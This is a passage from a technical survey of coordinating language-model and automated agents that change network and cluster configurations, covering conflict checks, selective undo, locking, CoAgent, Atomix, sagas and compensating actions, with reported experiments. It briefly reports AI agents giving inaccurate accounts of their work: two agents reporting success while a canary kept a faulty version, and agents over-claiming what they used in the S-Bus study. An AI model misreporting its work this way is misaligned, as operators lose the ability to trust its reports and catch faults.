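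Statesman provides stronger evidence than most systems in this field because it ran on production networks for months and managed 1.5 million settings and measurements. However, only two programs were in full use, with a third in a pilot, and Microsoft had built all three to work with Statesman. A supplier's agent that writes directly to devices would bypass the checker. One round of checks took between 0.5 and 7.6 seconds in most data centres, and Sun and colleagues advise that programs work on a scale of minutes. That pace suits agents that change configurations but is too slow for xApps.

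A plan that ends in a safe state can also pass through an unsafe one if its changes happen in the wrong order. For example, if a plan moves phones to another cell and puts their old cell to sleep, the phones must move first. Hou and Yang (2026), in *VeraRAN*, tested 177 plans from an AI planner with 35 billion parameters. Every command was valid by itself, but 51 of the plans could pass through an unsafe state if some commands took effect later than others. *VeraRAN* checks the possible delays in advance and adds waiting points where needed. Because a device can accept a command before carrying it out, the old cell goes to sleep only after there is evidence that the phones have moved. In a further test on 144 plans, limited to faults the method is designed to repair, it made every plan safe and left 87% of the pairs of actions free to run in any order.

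### Managing conflicts between xApps and rApps

Open radio networks have to manage conflicts faster. The O-RAN specification gives this job to the controller that runs the xApps. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) explains that the controller can give one xApp priority and reject conflicting instructions from the others, or it can modify the requested values.

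Operators can also estimate the damage before they install two xApps together. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) relies on the fact that the latest instruction determines a shared setting. If one xApp acts three times as often as another, its choices will be in force about three-quarters of the time. An operator can therefore test each xApp alone and weight the results by how often each acts.

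When two xApps request different transmission powers, a controller can also choose a value between them. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, choose this value using a digital twin, a simulation of the live network. Their controller keeps comparing the twin's predictions with real measurements. If the error grows too large, it stops using the twin and returns to the setting that has worked best so far. They measured regret, the gap between the achieved and best possible scores, using a score that combines throughput and power use. With a badly inaccurate twin, this fallback cut regret from 11.19 to 0.55. The test was a simulation, and the method assumes that the best setting changes little over time.

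Language models can help choose which applications (xApps) to run together. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two language-model agents for this. One selects xApps to meet an operator's requests, such as a minimum download speed, and screens them for direct and indirect conflicts. Ordinary software then starts the xApps and measures the results for two minutes. If any service misses its target, the other agent diagnoses the cause and the selection begins again. After ten failed attempts, existing services continue under their previous policies.

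In simulation, the team tested 17 xApps in ten situations with 29 new requests, six of them deliberately impossible. With GPT-OSS 120B, the system on average met every accepted target in 9.0 of the ten situations and accepted 15.4 requests. The most compliant conventional method succeeded in seven situations, but did so by accepting no new requests. The diagnostic agent mattered more with a weaker model, Qwen 72B, which succeeded in 7.8 situations with the agent and 5.2 without it.

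The team also tested the system on a live radio cell with two modems. In one case, the agent had to cap the data-encoding level for one modem at 4 while another request remained in force. Screening found no problem, but the level stayed at 9, and the agent rejected the request after three attempts. Only the live measurements could reveal this implicit conflict. The test shows that the method can work on real equipment, but a test on one small cell provides little evidence of how it would work in a large network.

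### When it is better to leave a conflict alone

Some conflicts resolve themselves. Agents often accept a range of values and act only when a measurement leaves that range. Two agents that share a setting can then settle on a value that satisfies both. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, derive a test for this. If the agents' targets for the same measure are r₁ and r₂, and they tolerate deviations of δ₁ and δ₂, their ranges overlap when:

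|r₁ − r₂| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

Suppose one agent wants 33 Mbit/s and another wants 23, and each tolerates a deviation of 10. The first accepts anything from 23 to 43 and the second anything from 13 to 33, so any value from 23 to 33 satisfies both. With more than two agents, some value satisfies them all if every pair of ranges overlaps.

In a simulated cell with ten phones, a throughput agent and an energy agent both controlled how much of the radio spectrum was in use. Each tolerated a deviation of 10 Mbit/s from its target. When their targets were up to 17 Mbit/s apart and both agents kept control, throughput fell outside their tolerated ranges by less than 0.2% on average. No intervention was necessary, and giving one agent priority made the outcome worse for the other.

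Overlapping ranges do not guarantee that an available setting will satisfy both targets. When the targets were 18 to 20 Mbit/s apart, the ranges still overlapped, but none of the six available spectrum settings produced a throughput inside the overlap, and the deviation rose to about 5.8%. When the targets were more than 20 Mbit/s apart, they were incompatible and the controller had to choose between them.

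Intervening also has drawbacks, such as extra signalling, delay and the loss of whatever the blocked action would have achieved. In *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) simulated four xApps and found an average of 118 conflicts per run. They estimated that in about 55% of the conflicts, the benefit of intervening did not outweigh the drawbacks.

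Their controller tolerated 13.4% of the conflicts, resolved 19.8% and postponed a decision on the rest. Its net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of a policy of always intervening, but its total benefit was slightly lower because it also passed up some useful interventions. A simpler rule, to intervene whenever the estimated benefit exceeded the cost, had the highest total. The benefits and costs come from a formula whose weights an operator can choose, so these results do not measure effects on customers' service.

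The same researchers measured service in a later simulation with 13 base stations and 117 phones, described in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026), by Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz. A coverage xApp tried to raise transmission power while an energy xApp tried to lower it. Every half second, the controller predicted the signal at the phone with the weakest reception, allowing for an error of 3.36 dB in either direction. If the signal would be strong enough even at the low end of that range, the controller allowed both instructions. If it would be too weak even at the high end, the controller reduced or blocked the power cut. Otherwise, it delayed the power cut for at most two cycles.

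| Policy | Throughput | Energy used by radio units | Decisions with too weak a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 68.40 Mbit/s | 4,512.7 J | 92.8% |
| Always favour the coverage xApp | 76.80 Mbit/s | 4,425.6 J | 78.5% |
| Tolerate, wait or intervene | 80.15 Mbit/s | 4,396.3 J | 58.2% |

Selective intervention gave the best results and never intervening gave the worst. In one run with 400 conflicts, the selective controller intervened in 280, 30% fewer than if it had intervened every time. It postponed another 101 but held back the power cut while it waited, so it let both instructions through unchanged in only 19 cases. Neither this study nor the cost-based one reports how many postponed conflicts ended by themselves. The clearest evidence for leaving agents alone therefore comes from Zolghadr and colleagues' simulation, where the agents' targets were compatible. In the larger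 simulation, the signal was usually too weak already, so there was little room to meet both xApps' targets.

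## Undoing one agent's changes while keeping the others'

When nobody catches a conflict in time, the operator has to decide which changes to reverse. The network between A and D is still in that position. Its old traffic of 8 Gbit/s and the new customer's 2 Gbit/s fill the path via C, while the links via B are asleep because of a fault that never existed. The operator could try three remedies:

| Remedy | Load via B | Load via C | Result |
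|---|---|---|---|
| Undo only the traffic agent's move | 8 Gbit/s, sent into sleeping links | 2 Gbit/s | The old traffic stops |
| Restore all configurations from before the alarm | 8 Gbit/s | 0 | The new customer loses service |
| Wake the links via B, then move the old traffic back | 8 Gbit/s | 2 Gbit/s | Everyone has service |

The last remedy reverses the energy agent's change, then the traffic agent's, and keeps the provisioning agent's. It works provided the operator waits until test packets cross the links before moving the traffic. All four invariants then hold, but there would be no spare capacity if either path failed, because the other would have to carry 8 + 2 = 10 Gbit/s, which is exactly its capacity.

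Undoing one agent's changes while keeping the others' puts the network in a state it has never been in before, so no checkpoint contains it. To work out what that state should be, someone has to know which changes depend on which others.

### Footprints

A task's footprint is the set of items that it reads and writes. Under the definition that Mraz and colleagues use, two tasks conflict if one writes an item that the other reads or writes. The footprints in the example are small:

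| Agent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic agent | Fault alarm for the path via B | Route of the old traffic |
| Energy agent | Load via B | Power setting of the links via B |
| Provisioning agent | Load via C | Route of the new customer's traffic |

The tasks conflict because the route of the old traffic determines the load on both paths. A program that only compared the names in this table would find no overlap, so somebody has to record that dependency. Lyu and colleagues note that a command can affect items it doesn't name.

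Microsoft's Statesman records such dependencies in its model of the network. According to Sun and colleagues, a program can query whether a path is currently available for changes, and Statesman computes the answer from the state of the equipment along it. A traffic program could therefore detect that the links via B were asleep before trying to use them.

### Reversing selected changes on real devices

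Commercial software can already reverse selected changes. Cisco's NSO, which configures many kinds of network device, calculates the inverse of each commit and stores it in a file. An operator can reverse a single commit, or that commit and everything after it (Swanborough, *How does NSO handle rollback?*). By default, NSO keeps 500 of these files.

If NSO had made all three changes between A and D, the working remedy would be two selective reversals with a pause between them. NSO has the inverse of each change, but the operator has to specify the order and timing of the reversals.

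Swanborough also warns that later commits may have changed values that the operator doesn't want to roll back. In *Rollback and Pre- and post-modification callbacks in NSO*, a Cisco employee posting as snovello describes small programs that run before or after NSO modifies a service. If these programs change NSO's database, deleting the service does not automatically undo those changes.

Inverting each command from newest to oldest isn't always enough either. In *A Reliable Network Management Workflow System at Scale*, Xia, Hsu and colleagues describe how Meta automates thousands of configuration changes a day. They found that a half-finished job needs its own order of reversal, so their system, Netgram++, plans rollbacks according to what the operations mean. For example, an agent can put links to sleep and go straight on to its next command, but after waking them it has to wait. Simply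 inverting the commands would move traffic back onto the links about a minute too early.

### Cascading undo

Databases have a stricter rule for dependent changes. Suppose one transaction writes a value, and a second reads it and uses it to write something else. If the database cancels the first transaction, it must also cancel the second, because the second relied on a value that has been undone. *The Problem* (Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, 1987), the opening chapter of a database textbook, describes this as a cascading abort, which can spread to any number of transactions. Databases usually prevent it by letting transactions read only committed values.

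That precaution would not have helped between A and D, because each agent had committed its change before the next one read anything. Lomet, Vagena and Barga (2006), in *Recovery from "Bad" User Transactions*, deal with this situation, in which a committed transaction later turns out to be wrong. Their database logs what every transaction reads and finds the damage as follows:

1. It marks everything the bad transaction wrote as damaged.
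2. It goes through the later transactions in order of time. If a transaction read anything damaged, the database marks everything that transaction wrote as damaged too.
3. It hides the damaged values, so that earlier valid ones become visible again.

In the paper's example, the first of six transactions is bad. Restoring the database to its state before that transaction would remove all six, but this method removes four and keeps two. An earlier paper, *Rewriting histories* (Liu, Ammann and Jajodia, 2000), proposed an algorithm for removing an attacker's transactions from a database's history.

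Between A and D, however, the method of Lomet and colleagues would undo too much. The energy and provisioning agents both read loads that the traffic agent had changed, so the method would reverse both agents' changes and cut off the customer, just as restoring the old configurations would.

### Reading a value and depending on it

A more precise test asks whether each later decision would still be justified after the reversal:

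| Agent | What it read | What its decision required | After the old traffic returns to B | Still justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy agent | 0 Gbit/s via B | No traffic via B | 8 Gbit/s via B | No |
| Provisioning agent | 8 Gbit/s via C | At least 2 Gbit/s free via C | 10 Gbit/s free for new customers | Yes |

The provisioning agent's decision remains sound even though the reversal changes a value it read. Only the energy agent's decision becomes invalid. With other numbers, the customer might have had to move. For example, if the traffic agent had shifted 9 Gbit/s away from path C and the provisioning agent had then admitted 2 Gbit/s there, returning the 9 Gbit/s would have overloaded the path.

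Researchers have built similar tests into software for agents. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) traces everything an agent derived from a faulty memory, keeps whatever has independent and trusted support, and reruns the rest. It repairs only the agent's own records and cannot reverse outside effects. *REVISE* (2026) handles instructions that change while agents are working, and keeps finished work that it can prove is still valid. *DART* (2026) is more cautious and does not roll back part of a task if committed later work depends on the state that would be removed. Applied to A and D, this rule would do no damage, but someone else would have to solve the problem.

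The main difficulty is finding out what a decision required, since a log of reads records only what the agent saw. Agents' own accounts are unreliable. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, found that agents over-claimed what they had used at a rate of 32% as judged by a language model and 49% as judged by people. S-Bus instead reconstructs agents' reads from their web traffic, but Lyu and colleagues point out that this method missed 74% of the reads in one of S-Bus's coding workloads.

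### Two-phase locking and optimistic control

An operator has less to untangle afterwards if agents cannot act on each other's unfinished work. Databases ensure this mainly in two ways.

With two-phase locking, a transaction must lock an item before using it. Several transactions can hold a read lock on the same item, but a write lock excludes all others. Each transaction acquires all its locks before releasing any, and usually releases them all at once when it commits. The outcome is serializable, but transactions can block each other. Suppose the traffic agent and the energy agent both hold read locks on the route and on the power settings via B. Neither can write until the other releases its locks. The system has to break this deadlock by undoing one agent's work and making it start again.

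Optimistic control uses no locks. A transaction records what it reads and keeps its writes in a private draft. When it tries to commit, the system checks whether anyone has changed the items it read. If so, the transaction starts again; otherwise, the draft takes effect. The tags that Lindblad proposes for NETCONF work in much the same way.

Both methods suit transactions that last milliseconds, but a language-model agent may need minutes to compute its output, and it keeps its locks throughout. If it has to start again, it loses that work. Agents also read broadly. An agent that lists a whole cluster before changing one program must either lock everything on the list or start again when anything on it changes, even if the change is irrelevant to its task.

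Optimistic control has another drawback on live systems, because a draft has no effect that an agent can observe. NETCONF can hold a new route in a draft, but traffic does not follow the route until someone commits it. An agent that needs to see how traffic responds before choosing its next step has to commit the change first.

Locking can still work well for conventional network automation. Netgram++ arranges network objects in a tree, so a job can lock a large or small part of the network. Xia and colleagues report that its locking and scheduling cut task time by 90.1%. But Netgram++ programs specify in advance which devices they will work on, while a language-model agent often finds out which devices it needs only as it works.

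### CoAgent: notify the agent and let it repair

CoAgent, the protocol that Lyu and colleagues designed for simultaneous writers, relies on an ability that database transactions lack. A language-model agent can judge whether a change matters to its plan, and can correct part of its work without starting again. CoAgent runs between the agents and the system they manage, and every action passes through it. Suppose it coordinates two agents:

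1. **Fixed order.** At launch, CoAgent decides that agent 1 comes before agent 2. The final state must match what they would have produced by working in that order, one after the other.
2. **Filtered reads.** Agent 2 can see agent 1's changes, but agent 1 cannot see agent 2's. If agent 2 has already changed a route, agent 1 still gets the old one, for example from a saved copy.
3. **Immediate writes.** Changes take effect at once, so agent 2 may write to an item before agent 1 does. If agent 2 simply replaced the old value, its value stays, since it would have replaced agent 1's anyway. If agent 2 added to the old value, CoAgent reverses that change, applies agent 1's and then applies agent 2's again.
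4. **Notifications.** When agent 1 changes something that agent 2 has read, CoAgent tells agent 2 before its next step. Agent 2 decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only what depends on it.
5. **Prepared inverses.** Before each write, the tool saves whatever it will need to reverse it. Before deleting a database, for example, it copies the contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards.
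6. **Held-back actions.** Some actions have no inverse, such as a payment or an email to an outsider. Agent 2 may take such an action only after agent 1 has committed.

Notifications go only from agent 1 to agent 2 because otherwise the agents might never finish. Suppose x and y both start at 8, agent 1 must set x to half of y, and agent 2 must set y to half of x. If each agent reacted to every change by the other, they would keep halving the values forever. With one-way notifications, agent 1 sets x to 4, agent 2 corrects y to 2, and both stop with the same values they would have reached by working in turn.

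### The trial release with the faulty program

Lyu and colleagues traced in detail the conflict that left a dormant fault in a cluster. A faulty update had given three services the wrong version of a program. A repair agent had to find and correct every affected service, while a release agent had to prepare a canary release for one of the three by copying the version that service was using.

The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed, so the canary was not on its list. The release agent read the version before the repair, so it built the canary from the faulty version. Both agents reported success. If they had worked one after the other, the canary would have ended up with the correct version in either order. If the release agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found the canary and corrected it too.

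The team then ran the same pair of tasks under each method:

| Method | Time | Correct result? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | 50.2 s | Yes | No interference |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | The canary kept the faulty version |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Yes | The agents deadlocked after about 16 s, and the release agent had to start again |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Yes | The release agent discarded about 32 s of work |
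| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes | The release agent corrected one setting |

With CoAgent, the repair agent corrected the service after 15.7 seconds, and the release agent received a notification. The release agent reread the version, found that only the canary's version was wrong, and replaced it, leaving the rest of the canary unchanged. The correction was finished 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's change, compared with about 29 seconds under optimistic control.

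The agents did not know about each other's changes. CoAgent supplied this information. Without coordination, a stronger model would have made the same error, because each step was correct when the agent took it.

### Results on ten pairs of tasks

The canary was one of the team's ten conflicting pairs of tasks, on which uncoordinated agents succeeded in only 13% of runs. The other methods compare with working in turn as follows:

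| Method | Speed | Text processed by the model | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | None of either kind |

CoAgent's share of correct runs was about 5% below that of agents working in turn. In five of CoAgent's 100 runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The agents used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such mistakes. The results show that notification can beat locks and restarts when conflicts are frequent. However, they come from pairs of agents, and all the cluster tests ran on a single server with no routers or customers, so they are weak evidence of how notification would work with dozens of agents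 on a large network.

### What CoAgent's guarantee requires

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's outcome is serializable under three assumptions. Each agent must succeed when it works alone. Every action must go through a tool that declares its complete footprint. An agent that receives a notification must repair its work correctly, which the test agents failed to do in 5% of runs.

Complete footprints may be the hardest of these to achieve in a network. A supplier's agent that writes directly to a router bypasses CoAgent. If a tool declares a change of route but not the resulting change in load, the energy agent would not be notified. In CoAgent, a separate language-model agent builds tools and declares their footprints. Over 71 cluster tasks it built 25 tools, 12 of which made changes, and it found a working inverse for all 12. A network would need the same work for its own commands,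 including the dependencies between devices.

Filtered reads could also cause disruption. If CoAgent has no suitable copy or recorded result, it may have to reverse agent 2's changes, let agent 1 take its reading, and leave agent 2 to decide whether to redo them. On a live network, that could mean moving 8 Gbit/s of customers' traffic back and forth for one test.

The guarantee also applies only once all the agents have finished and handled every notification. Agents that run continuous control loops never finish, and customers can notice inconsistencies before the guarantee applies.

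CoAgent would not have prevented the trouble between A and D, because the result was already serializable. It also could not reverse the traffic agent's change once the operator discovered the false alarm, because it deletes an agent's undo data when that agent commits. To reverse the change, the operator would need inverses that remain available after the commit, as in NSO, and a record of what the later agents had relied on.

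### A coding experiment with missing dependencies

Mraz and colleagues measured the effect of leaving part of a footprint out of a plan. They tested agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on four programming tasks and averaged the results over five runs.

One task was to remove an outdated option from Django, software for building websites. One agent edited the central component, and three others then updated the code that used it. The first agent also deleted a stored value that another part of the code still needed. The plan did not list this dependency, so each agent finished its own task and the error appeared only in the final tests. Running the tasks in the planned order did not prevent the error, because nobody had checked whether other code read the deleted value.

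When the agents worked one at a time, they made no errors. Working in parallel in the planned order took about 40% less time but caused conflicts. The team then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which identified the missing dependencies. The revised plan worked with both models and was 1.23 times as fast as working one at a time, at a similar cost.

The experiment shows that knowing the dependencies helps, but the planner found them only after a failure. On the easiest task, whose instructions already contained the important dependencies, agents corrected earlier faults themselves and finished up to 2.4 times as fast, even without coordination. On two tasks with less complete diagnoses, the planners produced faulty plans however the team scheduled the work. Networks may be harder still, since the simulated copy an operator uses to test a change may not behave exactly like the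 live network.

Mraz and colleagues propose that a coordinator log what every task reads and changes. To cancel a task, the coordinator would undo that task's changes and any tasks that had read them, while unrelated work continued. In the case of A and D, this would again cut off the customer unless an agent first judged that the customer's service could stay. Mraz and colleagues would allow such repairs, but don't say when to prefer them to rollback. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also traces which steps depend on a failed one, then either rolls those steps back or plans them again.

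### Atomix: fixed rules for each effect

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, leave less to the agents' judgement. A transaction in Atomix typically covers one round of reading, planning and acting. It has a number that determines its place in the order, and goes through these steps:

1. Atomix records what the transaction reads and what it may change. Reversible changes to outside systems take effect immediately, while emails, payments and other irreversible actions wait.
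2. When all the transaction's tool calls have ended, the coordinating program seals the footprint. Atomix cancels the transaction if it tries to add anything afterwards.
3. The transaction waits until every lower-numbered transaction that touches the same items has finished. If one of them has changed something it read, Atomix cancels it, reverses its effects where possible and tries again.
4. Otherwise the transaction commits, and Atomix releases the actions it was holding back.

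In one test, several agents worked on the same order in a simulated shop, some cancelling it and others changing the address. Without coordination, four agents caused three conflicts per run and eight caused seven. Atomix and optimistic control both had no conflicts, but optimistic control avoided them only by rejecting three changes per run with four agents and seven with eight.

Another test checked whether agents would send emails that belonged to cancelled work. Atomix sent none in 500 attempts. A system that made every change immediately and tried to compensate later sent 400, because a sent email can't be recalled.

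These guarantees depend on correct footprints too. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately declared footprints too narrowly, they counted 66 violations in 200 trials. Footprints that are too broad only make agents wait, so a cautious operator might declare every link on a path rather than one router. Atomix runs as a single process, and its tests covered shops, websites and desktop software but no networks. It also treats a commit as final, so it could not have reversed the traffic agent's finished change between A and D either.

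### Fixed rules or the agent's judgement

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, so their guarantees can be proved. But they detect overlap between footprints without distinguishing overlap that matters from overlap that doesn't. If one agent adds an irrelevant line to a log that another has read, optimistic control discards the second agent's work, whereas an agent can recognise that the line is irrelevant and carry on.

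But an agent sometimes gets this wrong. Five misjudgements in 100 runs may be tolerable for office tasks, but on a network with 200 such conflicts a day, the same rate would mean ten faulty repairs daily. The rate could be lower with better models, or higher on a system more complicated than the test cluster.

An operator can combine the two by letting agents propose repairs and having ordinary software check them. Mraz and colleagues suggest using invariants to decide whether to accept a repair. Between A and D, an agent might propose moving the old traffic back immediately. A checker would reject this because the traffic would not reach D, and the agent could then propose waking the links first. The agent might also propose disconnecting the customer, which the checker would reject because a customer with a contract would lose service. A poor judgement would then lead to another round of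 planning instead of an outage, as long as the invariants cover that harm.

Statesman's reasons for rejecting proposals already helped conventional programs in this way. A language-model agent could use the same feedback, but the tests of CoAgent and Atomix included neither a network nor such a checker.

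## Compensating actions when a change cannot be erased

Selective undo works on settings because a router accepts an old value as easily as a new one. But a change can also have effects outside the settings. Suppose the provisioning agent between A and D has emailed the new customer to confirm the service, and a badly timed route change has sent other customers' packets into sleeping links. Nobody can unsend the email or deliver the lost packets, but the operator can take compensating actions, such as sending a correction and refunding part of the bill.

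### How a compensation differs from an inverse

A compensation brings the system into a state that is acceptable now, given whatever others have done since, whereas an inverse restores an old value. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) worked out this difference for databases in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. They consider a transaction T whose results other transactions have already read. A compensation cancels T but, unlike a cascading abort, leaves their work in place. It guarantees only that the database ends up consistent, so the final state may differ from the one the database would have reached if T had never run.

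One example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may have caused the shop to order new stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets cash or store credit and whether the shop cancels the stock order, so neither can be worked out from the old values in the database.

A compensation always runs after the transaction it cancels, and its partial results are never visible to other transactions. Once started, it must complete. Korth and colleagues use the term broadly, for anything from plain undo to programs written for a single purpose.

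To judge a compensation, they compare what happened with a hypothetical run in which T never took place and only the dependent transactions ran. Let D stand for the dependent transactions' operations and C for the compensation. Suppose that C would cancel T exactly if it ran immediately afterwards, and that C and D commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. Then:

T, D, C = T, C, D = D

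A compensating action C should leave the work that depends on a change T as if T had never happened. Suppose agents have reserved 4 Gbit/s on a path. T reserves 2 more, and another agent then reserves 3, for a total of 9. If C subtracts 2, the total is 7, the same as 4 + 3 without T. If C instead restores the old value of 4, it erases the other agent's reservation.

The equation also assumes that the other agent would have made the same decision without T. Suppose the path holds 10 Gbit/s and a customer asks the other agent for 5. After T, only 4 are free, so the agent turns the customer away. Subtracting 2 later leaves a consistent total of 4, but without T the agent would have accepted the customer and the total would be 9. This is why Korth and colleagues model the transactions' programs, with their branches, as well as the operations the programs happened to perform. Researchers have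 proposed many other formal accounts, but the survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* found no accepted standard theory.

### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses long database transactions, which hold on to resources and delay shorter ones. It splits a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and lets other transactions run in between. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ, and the database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that has run. If step Tⱼ fails, it leaves no changes of its own because each step is atomic. The system then compensates for the earlier steps, newest first, by running Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

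Suppose a provisioning agent wants to move customer 7, who uses 3 Gbit/s, from the path via C to the path via B. It reserves 5 Gbit/s to leave room for growth:

| Step | Compensation | What remains after the compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve a 5 Gbit/s channel via B | Delete the channel | Other requests that agents refused in the meantime |
| 2. Announce the route via B to neighbouring routers, as a backup | Withdraw the route | Nothing lasting, once the neighbours have recalculated their routes |
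| 3. Make the route via B the preferred one | Make the route via C preferred again | Any packets lost during the two switches |
| 4. Tell the customer that the move is complete | Send a correction | The customer has read the first message |

After step 3, the agent tests the connection and finds that customer 7's packets are not arriving. It does not send the message in step 4, and instead runs the compensations for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order. The order matters because deleting the channel first would remove capacity that the customer's traffic is still using.

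Now suppose that a traffic agent looks for room for customer 8 before the test fails. Step 1 has already committed, so the agent finds a 5 Gbit/s channel of which customer 7 needs only 3 Gbit/s, and it puts customer 8's 2 Gbit/s there. Compensations 3 and 2 still work because they affect only customer 7's routes, but compensation 1 no longer works because deleting the channel would cut off customer 8.

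Shrinking the channel from 5 to 2 Gbit/s would work. It also passes the test of Korth and colleagues if the traffic agent would itself have otherwise reserved 2 Gbit/s for customer 8. But the person who wrote "delete the channel" next to step 1 could not have known that someone else would be using it.

Compensation 3 has a similar weakness. When customer 7 moves to B, 3 Gbit/s become free via C, and if another agent assigns that capacity elsewhere, customer 7 cannot return. The saga has to keep it reserved until the test succeeds, so customer 7 temporarily holds 8 Gbit/s on two paths to use 3. The provisioning agent could also label the new channel as provisional so that other agents leave it alone. Both precautions bring back some of the waiting that sagas are meant to avoid.

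Software engineers limit the problem by choosing the order of steps. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, distinguishes three kinds of step: those with a compensation, the pivot, after which the saga must run forward, and later steps that the system can retry until they succeed. In the example, the move to B becomes the pivot once it has passed the test. If the email in step 4 then fails to send, the agent sends it again and leaves the customer on the new path.

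### Who writes the compensation

Korth and colleagues wrote that software can sometimes derive a compensation from the original program, the current state and the log, while in other cases a programmer has to write it in advance. An operator can now also ask a language model to work one out when something fails.

Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, documentation for a platform that resumes programs after a crash, shows compensating actions written in advance. In its example, an agent books a hotel and a flight. The developer of each booking tool also writes a cancellation, which the tool adds to a list before making the booking, so a booking whose reply never arrives still has a cancellation on the list. If a later step fails permanently, the platform runs the listed cancellations in reverse order. CoAgent's tools likewise prepare the inverse of each write before making it. A tool's developer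 understands the tool well but has to guess what other agents will do with its results.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the compensation from data saved when the change is made. The agent's database requests go through a proxy, an intermediary program that wraps each change in a single transaction. The proxy saves the rows the change will affect, makes the change, and records which rows it touched. To roll back, it works through its log from newest to oldest, restoring the old values and deleting the rows the agent added. Planarian also restores the agent's own files and running programs to the same point. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt and receives a description of the restored state.

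Planarian added 3% to the completion time of 50 database tasks, even though it saved a restore point after every request. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded requests for this test, so it measures the overhead and not how well an agent uses rollback. Elsewhere in the paper, they report an improvement of up to 15 times, but this is in scores on the video game Mario.

Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the part of the service that the agent uses. This is a serious limitation in networks, where restoring an old value can erase another agent's work. Planarian also lets an agent try several alternatives at once in separate copies of its environment. It bars the extra copies from any outside service whose changes can be compensated for but not erased, because one attempt could otherwise interfere with another.

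### SagaLLM and the planning model

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives a language model a much larger role. The model plans a job for several agents, and each operation gets a compensating action. Outside the model, the system records the data the job works on, the dependencies between operations, and each operation with its inputs, outputs and reasons. After a failure, the system follows the dependencies to decide what to compensate. Separate agents, each with a short context, check the plans against the stated limits.

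In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM and four standalone language models on four planning problems. In one, Pat has to drive to an airport to collect two friends before a wedding, but an accident at 1 p.m. triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which Pat left for the airport after 1 p.m., although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. Claude 3.7 detected the accident but did not change the driving time.

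These mistakes matter because an agent with a false account of what has happened will compensate the wrong steps. SagaLLM addresses this by keeping a permanent record of completed actions. When a disruption occurs during a journey, the system also adjusts only the affected part. If the accident happens 10 minutes into a 40-minute drive, the remaining 30 minutes become 90, so the whole drive takes 100 minutes.

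The experiments provide little evidence of how reliable SagaLLM is. Chang and Geng compare individual plans and give no success rates. They report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but OpenAI's o1 also produced a plan that got everyone to the wedding photographs on time. The models are now old, and the problems involved schedules, with no outside system that a wrong compensation could damage.

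### Robust Agent Compensation and the objection to model-written recovery

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the plan's code, find a compensation for each tool and choose the compensation's inputs. The model can get any of these wrong. In the network saga, it might pick the right tool for deleting a channel but pass it the identifier of somebody else's channel.

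RAC leaves the agent's reasoning alone and puts fixed recovery code around its tools:

1. It logs the start, result and any error of each tool call.
2. When a call fails, it retries if the error looks temporary, and otherwise asks a language model for an alternative tool.
3. If that fails too, it goes through the log in reverse and runs the compensation for each completed call.
4. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

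Developers can specify which tool compensates for another tool's action, either when they set up the agent or in the tool's description. RAC queries a language model only if neither place specifies a compensating tool.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain agent, which they tested with and without instructions on how to recover. Three of the tasks contained failures that the task description did not mention. Each system tried each task three times, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

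| Task | Plain agent | Plain agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the clearest test of compensation because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. When the team repeated it with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three times. But on the permanent breakdown, GPT-5.4 enabled both plain agents to succeed every time. There were too few runs to tell whether better models need less help.

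In an extra run of the permanent breakdown without limits on cost, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. On a live network, each compensation could have been another change to a router, which is a strong reason to limit how a planner reacts to failure. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the published SagaLLM code did not run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it.

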